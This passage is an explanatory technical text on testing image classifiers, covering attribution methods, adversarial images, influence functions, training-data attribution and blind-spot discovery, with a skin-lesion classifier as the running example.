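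The best method therefore depends on the task. Grad-CAM suits a quick search through many photographs because it is fast and its maps depend on the trained weights. Integrated gradients with noise baselines is better supported for finding small details such as ruler marks, although 16 baselines with 100 steps each require about 1,600 gradient calculations per image. RISE and LIME suit a hospital that can see only a product's outputs, and RISE has the stronger recent results. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are poor choices for explaining why a network chose melanoma over a benign mole.

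Whichever method the hospital uses, it should then hide the highlighted region with at least two different fillers, such as a blur and a patch of normal skin. If the melanoma score falls only with the blur, the blur itself may have caused the drop.

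## Finding weak points with adversarial images and influential training images

A CNN's prediction can flip after a change too slight for a person to notice, if many pixels shift together in the right pattern. The altered photograph, called an adversarial image, shows how close the original lies to the boundary between the two labels. A tester can also leave the photograph unchanged and look for the training images that influenced where the boundary lies.

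### The smallest change that flips a prediction

In the paper that compared single units with random directions, Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the smallest change r that makes a network give image x a different label l:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here f gives the network's label, ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and x + r must still be a valid image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recall from that work that altered ImageNet images could be so close to the originals that people saw no difference. The same altered image also often fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture or different training images, which researchers call transfer.

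Goodfellow and colleagues explain the small size of the changes by the large number of inputs. Take a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value shifts by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

ε × m × n

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the weights average 0.01 in size, shifting every value by 1 percent of the range in the direction that raises the score increases it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the shifts had random signs instead, their effects would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically change by only about 0.04. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still be easy to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes.

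The same calculation gives the shift needed to cancel a score. For a score of 3, each value has to shift by only 3 / (0.01 × 150,528), or about 0.002, which is half the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

A CNN's score is not a simple weighted sum, but its gradient shows which way to shift each pixel. The fast gradient sign method uses this to build an adversarial image in one step:

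x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels. With this method, Goodfellow and colleagues made a convolutional network misclassify 87 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger method, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each.

The argument from the number of inputs does not fully describe real networks because it relies on the slope at the original image. A CNN that replaces negative values with zero is linear only within small regions of the input space, so its slope can change from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does.

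Finding an adversarial image is weak evidence of any particular flaw, because testers can find one for most photographs. The test is more informative if the change is limited to one area. A hospital could look for the smallest change to a ruler in a photograph that turns "benign" into "melanoma", then do the same for a patch of skin of equal size. If a much smaller change to the ruler is enough, the network's score is more sensitive to that area. Even then, the network may be responding to the altered marks as some other pattern, not as a ruler.

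*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes only one pixel of an image, by any amount, to make a network mislabel it. The search for that pixel needs only the network's output probabilities. It starts with 400 candidates, each with a position and a colour, and repeatedly combines them and keeps the better ones. The attack changed AlexNet's label for 16 percent of ImageNet test images. For three CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, the share was between 23 and 35 percent.

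The paper's headline figure of 68 percent comes from a different version of the CIFAR-10 test set, in which many images already had blur, rotation or bad pixels. On ImageNet, the networks' average confidence in the wrong label was only 23 percent, so some of these photographs may already have been close to a decision boundary. The result still shows that a prediction can depend on a detail irrelevant to the task.

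### Flaws in the network or features of the data

Researchers disagree about what adversarial images reveal. Some think they exploit accidents of a particular network, which better training would remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of them exploit patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see.

In their definitions, y is 1 for one label and −1 for the other, and f(x) is the strength of a feature in image x, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image.

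Suppose a lesion's outline and a faint texture both have an average of 0.6. If the permitted change can lower the outline's value by at most 0.1, its worst-case average is 0.5, so it is robust. If the same change can lower the texture's value by 0.9, its worst-case average is −0.3, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy on unaltered images, so it doesn't favor the outline over the texture.

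To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to a person:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose a new label for it, such as "deer".
2. Alter the image very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a deer.
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a cat, with the label "deer".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

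They chose the new labels in two ways. In the random version, each cat could get any label. In the fixed version, all cats got the same new label, so a network that learned to recognize cats by their visible features would get them wrong in the test. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
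| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks learned to recognize real deer from pictures that looked like other things, so the slight changes to those pictures must have contained information about deer.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They took a network that was harder to fool because it had been trained on adversarial images, and made new training images that kept mainly the features this network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new images was also considerably harder to fool. How easily a network is fooled therefore depends on its training data as well as its training method.

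### The published responses

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses to this work in the journal Distill, Goh (2019) asked whether the altered images might contain faint traces of visible, robust features. He trained a simple linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random new labels, it reached 23.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so part of the 63.3 percent may come from such traces. With fixed new labels, it reached only 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label experiment is therefore the stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

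Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial images without useful features also exist. He searched for changes that fooled one ResNet-18 while ten others still gave the correct label. These images fooled the first network 98.6 percent of the time, but they made a newly trained network choose the same wrong label only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary PGD images.

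He then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of image. A network trained on ordinary PGD images got 23.7 percent of the normal test labels right, while one trained on the new images got 2.5 percent. The second network had learned to give the visible objects their wrong labels, which it predicted for 75.9 percent of the test images.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10 percent of the labels wrong. A good classifier could withstand shifts of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. After a ResNet-18 had memorized the wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 changed its answer for almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one pass through the training images, so the fragility came from memorization.

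*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that adversarial images can also come from flaws in a network, but claims that fixing those flaws will not remove all such images. It adds that Nakkiran's images neither transferred between networks nor taught a new network anything useful, which supports a link between transfer and real features.

A tester can check whether an adversarial image also fools independently trained networks. If it does, it probably exploits a pattern in the data that they all learned, and retraining with a new random start is unlikely to help. If it fools only one network, the cause is more likely a quirk of that network. This test doesn't identify the pattern, and people may have no name for a pattern they can't perceive.

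### Fragility from features that share units

Recent work examines superposition, in which features share units, as a possible cause of adversarial vulnerability. When features share units, an attacker can change one feature by making small changes to many others. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with "ruler" by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the ruler reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although the photograph contains no ruler. Such combinations hardly ever occur naturally, so ordinary test images would not reveal the problem.

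Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks whose feature directions they could read from the weights. To move an input from class j to class k, the best attack changes each input value in proportion to

v · (w_k − w_j)

where v is the direction in which that value moves the activations, and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network reads as evidence for the two classes. In networks with three times as many classes as units, the changes found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When a network had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

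The same mechanism could explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. In these networks, correlations in the training data determined how the features were arranged. Attacks transferred 5 percent of the time between networks trained on uncorrelated data, and 98 percent of the time when strong correlations had made the networks arrange their features almost identically.

In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer before the ten class scores. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The other scores that an attack changes may therefore show which classes share units, but mainly in networks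 with a very narrow layer.

The evidence for CNNs is less direct. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used sparse autoencoders to count active features in a ResNet-18. In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, but images from the one-step method activated only 2 percent more. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations better for networks trained to resist attacks, which suggests that these networks have less superposition.

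However, Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in the ResNet, so they could not test whether it causes the fragility. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial images to exist, but not necessary. Nakkiran's squares are an example with a different cause.

### Deriving the influence of a training image

An adversarial image shows that a decision boundary is close, but not how training put it there. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics to estimate how removing a training image would change a prediction, without retraining the network.

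Let L(z, θ) be the error on training example z for a network with weights θ. Training finds the weights θ* that minimize the average error over n examples,

R(θ) = (L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)) / n

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The best weights move by some small amount Δ. At any minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

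For small changes, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ*) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient of the average error changes in each direction. The term ∇R(θ*) is zero because θ* was already a minimum. Leaving out products of the two small quantities ε and Δ gives

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

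Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

To estimate how the removal changes the error on a test image t, one multiplies Δ by the gradient of that error:

change in test error ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ*) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

If the result is negative, the training example was harmful for this prediction, because removing it would lower the error.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, its training data are 1, 2 and 6, and its error on each example z is ½(θ − z)². The best weight is the mean, 3. The gradient for an example is θ − z, which is 3 − 6 = −3 for the last one, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change the weight by (1/3) × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The actual new weight is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

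The estimate is too small because it ignores that removing one example gives the others more weight. With three examples, the true change is 3/2 times the estimate, but with 10,000 it would be only 1.0001 times. This error becomes negligible for large training sets, though neural networks introduce other errors.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test image's gradient iteratively, without writing out the Hessian. They need to do this only once per test image, and then multiply the result by each training image's gradient to get that training image's influence.

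### What influence functions found in images

Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. One was an Inception network in which they trained only the last layer. The other was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which compared images pixel by pixel. Both correctly recognized a picture of a fish, but for different reasons. For the support vector machine, the influential training images were those with pixels similar to the picture's. Images of fish helped it recognize the fish, and images of dogs mostly hurt. For the Inception network, the two most helpful images showed the distinctive features of clownfish, and some images of dogs also helped.

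Two classifiers can thus give the same correct answer but depend on different training images. In the ruler case, a tester could check whether the most harmful training images for a false alarm are melanomas with rulers or melanomas that resemble the mole. The ranking alone would not show which feature caused the error, since the same photographs may also share a camera or a skin tone.

In a second experiment, Koh and Liang used the formula to calculate which pixel changes in a training image would most increase the error on a chosen test image. They applied these changes in steps too small to see, then retrained the last layer. The original network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. When they targeted these 591 images one at a time, changing a single training image out of 1,800 flipped 57 percent of the predictions. Changing two flipped 77 percent, and changing ten flipped all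 but one. In one test, the most influential training image showed both a dog and a fish, and it was also the training image for which the network's prediction was least certain.

Zhang and Zhu group influence functions with adversarial images because of attacks like this one. However, changing a test image measures how sensitive the trained network is to its input, while changing training images measures how much a prediction depends on a few training examples.

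Influence functions can also help find wrong labels. An image with a wrong label tends to have a large error and to make the network fit its other examples less well. Koh and Liang therefore ranked training examples by how much the error on each would rise if training left it out. In a collection of 4,147 emails, they reversed 10 percent of the "spam" labels and then checked the examples in order of this ranking. This found the wrong labels faster than checking the examples with the largest error or checking examples at random. The test used a simple linear classifier and no images, so it does not show how well the ranking works for a CNN.

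### When the estimates fail

The derivation assumes training has reached the single best set of weights. A CNN has many minima, and engineers often stop training before it reaches any of them. Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a CNN that had not finished converging. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in error was 0.86. However, the network had only 2,616 weights and learned to read handwritten digits. Koh and Liang also measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

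The result does not carry over reliably to larger networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that estimates for neural networks often match the results of retraining poorly. It finds that the estimates come closer to how the network would change if its weights and predictions had to stay near their present values.

Influence functions also estimate the effect of one example at a time. If 500 training melanomas have rulers, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though removing all 500 would change the network's behavior. Koh and Liang call the effect of removing such large groups an open question. They had better results with a tiny group. In records of 20,000 diabetic patients, they kept only four children, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after treatment. For one child the classifier got wrong, these four records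 were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential ones.

### Later methods and how to score them

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the cost by compressing each training example's gradient into a shorter list of numbers. It also averages over several trained networks, so the result depends less on the accidents of one training run. *FrED* (2026) traces the now common test of such methods, the linear datamodeling score, to the same work. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the procedure for a single test image:

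1. Choose many random subsets of the training images.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output for the test image.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the method gave to the images in it.
4. Calculate the correlation between the ranking of these sums and the ranking of the recorded outputs.

Suppose a method gives three training images scores of 3, 1 and −2. These scores sum to 4 for the subset with the first and second images, 1 for the first and third, and −1 for the second and third. If networks retrained on these subsets give outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the rankings agree and the method's score is 1. Outputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would give the same score, so it does not show whether a method predicts the size of a change.

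Two networks trained on the same subset also give different outputs, because training is partly random. This noise can make a good method look worse than it is. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines the score using the average output over repeated training runs and derives a correction for the remaining noise.

Adding up individual scores can also hide joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a mathematical example with four groups of training data. In terms of the ruler case, let groups 1 and 2 contain melanomas with rulers and groups 3 and 4 moles without them. Suppose that the network learns to use rulers only if it sees at least one group of each kind:

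| Groups used for training | Sum of scores, if each group gets 0.25 | Does the network learn the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | Yes |

All four groups play the same role, so a fair method gives them equal scores. Every pair of groups then has the same summed score, so the sums can't be used to predict which pairs teach the network to use rulers.

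*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole subsets of training images instead of single images. It estimates how much more uncertain a prediction would become without each subset. This favours varied subsets over near-copies of one image, which would help if a hospital's collection contained several photographs of the same lesion.

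Many current comparisons of these methods use language models. *Bergson* (2026), a software library, compares four methods on GPT-2, using 50 test items and 400 retrained models. For three of them (MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC), it obtained scores comparable to those their developers had published. This is evidence that the published results are repeatable, but it does not show how accurate the methods are for an image classifier.

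A more direct check is the brittleness test, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses alongside the linear datamodeling score. The test measures how many of the highest-ranked training images must be removed before a retrained network changes its prediction. For a false alarm on a mole with a ruler, the hospital could retrain the network once without the highest-ranked melanomas and once without the same number of melanomas chosen at random. If the false alarm disappears only in the first case, and does so in several training runs, the prediction depends on the highest-ranked images.

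## Finding groups of images the network gets wrong

Removing training images can show what one false alarm depends on, but not whether the false alarm is an isolated case. If a skin classifier errs on most moles of a certain kind, its average accuracy may hide the problem, especially when such moles are rare. A blind spot, which many papers call an "error slice", is a coherent group of images on which a network errs much more often than elsewhere.

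Blind spots are most dangerous when the network is confident. A hospital might have doctors review every uncertain prediction, but this would not catch a mole that the classifier wrongly labels as melanoma with 99 percent confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call these errors "unknown unknowns". They expect errors caused by a gap in the training data to cluster, because the gap affects every image of the missing kind.

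### Searching with a limited number of labels

Their method looks for wrong predictions of one chosen label, such as "cat", among images whose correct labels nobody has recorded. A person can supply the correct labels, but only for a limited number of images:

1. Select the images that the classifier labels "cat" with a confidence above a threshold, which was 0.65 in the experiments.
2. Divide them into partitions, so that images in the same partition have similar features and similar confidence scores. Each partition comes with a short description of its features.
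3. Have the person label one random image from each partition.
4. Choose the partition with the highest value of uᵢ + √(2 log N / Nᵢ), have the person label another image from it, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Here uᵢ is the average reward from partition i, where each error found adds 1 and each label subtracts a small amount. Nᵢ is the number of labels used on that partition, and N is the total. The second term favours partitions with few labels, in case the first draws missed their errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight as a partition empties, because each error found leaves fewer in the partition. Researchers call such a rule a bandit algorithm, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds.

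Suppose a classifier confidently identifies 1,000 images as cats and is wrong about 50 of them. If 40 of the errors lie in one partition of 80 images, labelling that partition finds all 40, while labelling 80 images at random finds about four. But the tester does not know in advance which partition to choose. With 12 partitions, labelling three images from each uses 36 of the 80 labels and has an 88 percent chance of revealing at least one error in the bad partition. Using the other 44 labels there would bring the total to about 24 errors. Exploring the other partitions for longer would find fewer.

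Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, half for training and half for testing. They kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training set, so a classifier could separate the two by colour alone. The bandit algorithm often chose partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It chose a partition of white cats less often, because the classifier mislabelled few of them. The method also came closer to the best possible sequence of choices than methods that labelled the least confident predictions or the images least like the training set.

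To measure how strongly the errors cluster, the researchers calculated the entropy of their distribution over the partitions:

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all errors in partition i. A lower value means that the errors are concentrated in fewer partitions. If the ten remaining errors in the example lie in ten different partitions, the entropy is 1.39, compared with 3.58 for errors spread evenly over all 12. That is a reduction of 61 percent. In the experiments, which also covered three collections of text, the entropy was 32 to 37 percent lower than with random partitions of the same sizes.

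Unlike Zhang and Zhu's account of thousands of groups in a CNN's feature space, the paper treats the classifier as a black box and uses only its labels and confidence scores. The paper's image features record which superpixels (the kind of segments LIME uses) a photograph contains. The main results are for decision trees, so they do not show how well the method would work on a CNN, although a tester can apply it to one. Results for neural networks and other models are in an appendix. Success also depends on the features. If none of them separates white dogs from white cats, the search can do no better than random labelling.

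### Clustering images together with their errors

Later methods usually start from a test set with correct labels. The errors are then known, and the task is to find out what they have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, represent each photograph by its CLIP embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP produces for it. They then fit a model in which every group j has a typical embedding, true label and prediction. An image with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ belongs to group j with a probability proportional to

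P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

If γ is 0, images are grouped only by appearance, so moles with a ruler go into the same group whether or not the network classified them correctly. With a large γ, the false alarms form their own group, even if they look just like moles that the network got right.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known blind spots, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each blind spot involved a rare subgroup, a misleading correlation or wrong labels in the training data. Domino found 36 percent of them, while earlier methods found at most 23 percent. But for misleading correlations, sorting the images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's model. When one cue causes most of the false alarms, listing the false alarms may already give a group made up mostly of images with that cue.

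*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot. For the images of one class, PlaneSpot compresses the activations of the tested network's last hidden layer into two numbers, adds the network's confidence as a third, and groups images with similar values. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A group with 10 errors in 20 images scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and ranks above one with 20 errors in 100 images, which scores 4.

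### Describing a group in words

Someone still has to work out what the images in a group share. To do this automatically, Domino takes the group's average embedding, subtracts the average for its most common class, and selects the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the difference. For a group of moles with rulers, the subtraction should remove most of "mole" and leave "ruler". On photographs, the top-ranked phrase out of thousands was the correct name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of blind spot.

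*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) generates longer explanations for errors in object detection. One model answers questions about each error and its surroundings, and a language model summarizes the answers for the whole group. In one case, a car detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar. Experts can also describe a group themselves and check how the detector performs on it.

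In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) have experts first list attributes that matter for safety, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing colour. CLIP then labels every image with these attributes, and a search finds the combinations on which the network performs worst. Each group has a clear meaning, but CLIP's labelling mistakes distort the group's measured error rate.

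Suppose a network errs on 40 percent of photographs with rulers and 10 percent of those without. If only 70 percent of the photographs that CLIP labels "ruler" contain one, the measured error rate for that group is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 percent. If 10 percent of those labelled "no ruler" do contain one, the measured rate for that group is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 percent. A tester who has checked CLIP's labels on a sample can solve these two equations for the true rates. This correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. For example, a faint ruler might be harder for CLIP to detect and also less likely to mislead the network.

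### Which blind spots the methods miss

A trained network may have blind spots that nobody planted, so a reported group that matches none of the planted ones is not necessarily a mistake. To avoid this problem, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a test that uses simple artificial images. A ResNet-18 learns to detect whether an image contains a square, while other properties vary, such as the presence of a circle, its colour and the background. To plant a blind spot, they mislabel the training images in a chosen group, such as all images with both a square and a circle. The resulting networks were about 99 percent accurate outside the blind spots and close to 0 percent inside them.

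A reported group counts as correct if at least 80 percent of its images lie in one blind spot. A blind spot counts as found if its correct groups together cover at least 80 percent of it. The table gives averages over 100 combinations of images, network and blind spots. It also gives results for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where both thresholds were 50 percent. Spotlight and Barlow are earlier methods. Spotlight clusters the network's activations, and Barlow builds decision trees on the features of a second network that resists adversarial changes.

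| Method | Blind spots found, artificial images | False discoveries, artificial images | Blind spots found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four methods found fewer blind spots when a network had two or three instead of one. They often merged several into a single group, which explains many of the failures. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots. On COCO, for example, blind spots like "elephants with people" were harder to find than ones like "zebras".

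How well the methods found a blind spot also depended on the property that defined it. All of them were worse at finding blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. This dependence was weaker for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the tested network's activations, than for Domino and Barlow, which rely on another network.

Choosing settings is also difficult. Two settings for Spotlight did almost equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow blind spots. A tester can choose good settings on SpotCheck because the true blind spots are known, but a hospital doesn't know them for its own classifier.

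### When a reported group is not a blind spot

SpotCheck's low false discovery rates come from networks that failed on almost every image in a blind spot. Real failures may be much less clear-cut, and a method that searches for groups with high error rates may return only the misclassified members of a group. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 mole photographs contain rulers, and that the network misclassifies 18 of these and 42 of the other 700. The error rate is 6 percent with or without a ruler. Yet a method could return just the 18 misclassified photographs with rulers, and a tester would see a group in which every photograph has a ruler and the network misclassified all of them.

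Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw false conclusions from such groups. They trained a ResNet-18 on COCO without planting any flaws and showed groups of images to 15 computer science students. The students described the kinds of images they thought the network did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected images matching each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the whole class.

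The descriptions were correct for 73 percent of Domino's groups, 49 percent of PlaneSpot's and 35 percent of random sets of errors. These figures cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough matching images. Only the difference between Domino and the random sets was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's lead on planted blind spots therefore did not carry over to natural errors.

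Groups whose images mostly matched a student's description were no more likely than groups overall to be real blind spots. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown matched the description, it was correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all groups from the two methods. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

A hospital should therefore treat a group as a hypothesis and count the errors among all photographs of moles with rulers, including those the method left out of the group. Using photographs that were not part of the search also guards against patterns that arose by chance. *GH-ESD* (2025) includes a similar check in its search for errors in object detection and segmentation, proposing failure patterns and verifying them statistically.

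### Choosing groups for their coherence

Most benchmarks judge whether a group is coherent by comparing it with labelled subgroups, so they cannot recognize a pattern that nobody labelled. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure that needs no such labels. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in an outside embedding such as CLIP's. A group's compactness is the number of links between its members divided by its size. Their method then looks for the group, up to a chosen size, with the highest value of

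(total error) + λ × (number of links within the group)

where λ sets the importance of coherence.

On 886 planted cases from Domino's benchmark, 47 to 61 percent of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to the planted blind spot, depending on its type. Domino reached 36 to 53 percent. PlaneSpot reached only 18 to 29 percent, although it had come first on SpotCheck, so the ranking of these methods depends on the benchmark.

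In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA, the new method found a group of blond people whose sampled photographs all showed men. The network classified 33.8 percent of this group correctly, compared with 76.4 percent of all blond people. Among people without blond hair, the method found a group of women in vintage-style photographs, whom the network classified correctly 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent for all people without blond hair.

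The method also scored highest on compactness in these comparisons, but this is weak evidence in its favor because compactness is part of what it maximizes. Compactness also doesn't rule out false discoveries, since Johnson and colleagues found that coherent groups can still mislead.

### Adding medical reports and patient data

A medical image often comes with text that can help identify a group. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) applied Domino's grouping step to embeddings of chest X-rays, doctors' reports and metadata, such as the angle of the X-ray. They planted three kinds of failure in ResNet-18 classifiers. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked images that belonged to the planted blind spot. "No grouping" is the share among all misclassified images.

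| Input to the grouping | Misleading correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Report and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Metadata only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| No grouping | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Metadata worked so well on the rare subgroup because that subgroup consisted of X-rays taken from the side, and the metadata include the angle. When the training labels were wrong, grouping by the images alone was no better than looking at all the errors. In that case, the network also made many mistakes outside the planted blind spot, and these dominated the groups.

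To explain a group, Liu and colleagues look for words that are more common in the texts of its misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. For a classifier that had learned a false link between medical devices and healthy lungs, these words included "tube" and "line". In another result, the word "portable" was an indirect clue to a blind spot for X-rays taken from the front, because portable machines usually take that view. A hospital should therefore check whether such a word names the feature causing the errors or only something that occurs with it.

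### Searching with output probabilities only

All these methods need a collection of images. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, search with generated pictures instead and use nothing from the network except its output probabilities:

1. Generate a picture from a short text, such as "a picture of a bird".
2. Record the probability that the network gives to the chosen class.
3. Have one language model suggest how to change the text, given whether the probability is rising and how far it still has to go.
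4. Have a second language model rewrite the text, and repeat.

UNBOX looks for possible blind spots by having another model describe each generated picture that gets a high probability, then counting which descriptions occur most often. On Waterbirds, a collection in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the most frequent descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, water, waves and sea animals often triggered the class "snorkel" even when no snorkel was visible.

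The search maximizes a class score and does not look for errors, so "water" is only a candidate cue. A tester still needs photographs of waterbirds on land to measure how often the network fails. The image generator may also add water to pictures of ducks whether or not the network responds to it. Even so, when Carnemolla and colleagues retrained the network using groups based on the descriptions, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.6 to 88.6 percent, close to the 89.9 percent achieved with the true groups.

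UNBOX has trouble with textures and other details that are hard to put into words, which could be a serious limitation for skin images. It is also slow, taking about four hours per class to run a full search of 1,000 steps on two high-end graphics processors.

### Whose features define the groups?

Domino and many later methods form groups in the embedding of another model, such as CLIP. If CLIP gives two kinds of mole almost the same embedding, clustering cannot separate them, even if the CNN being tested fails on only one kind. A group that is coherent for CLIP also may not correspond to any feature of the CNN. The CNN does make the errors in such a group, but their cause may differ from what the group's description suggests. For example, a classifier that fails on moles with rulers might be responding to the lighting in those photographs.

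Using the CNN's own activations avoids this mismatch but can make groups harder to find. For networks trained on photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings increased the share of highest-ranked images that were correct by nearly 15 percentage points over the network's last-layer activations. The gap was much smaller for misleading correlations. A network must encode a cue to rely on it, but it may never have learned what distinguishes a rare subgroup. The network's own activations are a reasonable choice for checking whether it relies on rulers, but an outside embedding is better for finding a rare type of mole.

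Some methods make the network's features easier to group or describe. *CASPER* (2026) describes LADDER, which translates the classifier's features into a space shared with text and compares their averages for correctly classified and misclassified images. It also describes a method by Olesen and colleagues that compresses the features with a small layer, trained on the original task to preserve the information relevant to the prediction. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters a network's predictions of named concepts, so it requires a network designed to make them.

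For an ordinary CNN, a hospital can use CLIP to find and describe a group of images the classifier gets wrong, then train a probe on the classifier's activations to detect the feature in that description, such as a ruler. If even a powerful probe cannot detect rulers in the last hidden layer, the final score is unlikely to depend on them, and the errors probably have another cause.

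## Detecting reliance on the wrong cues

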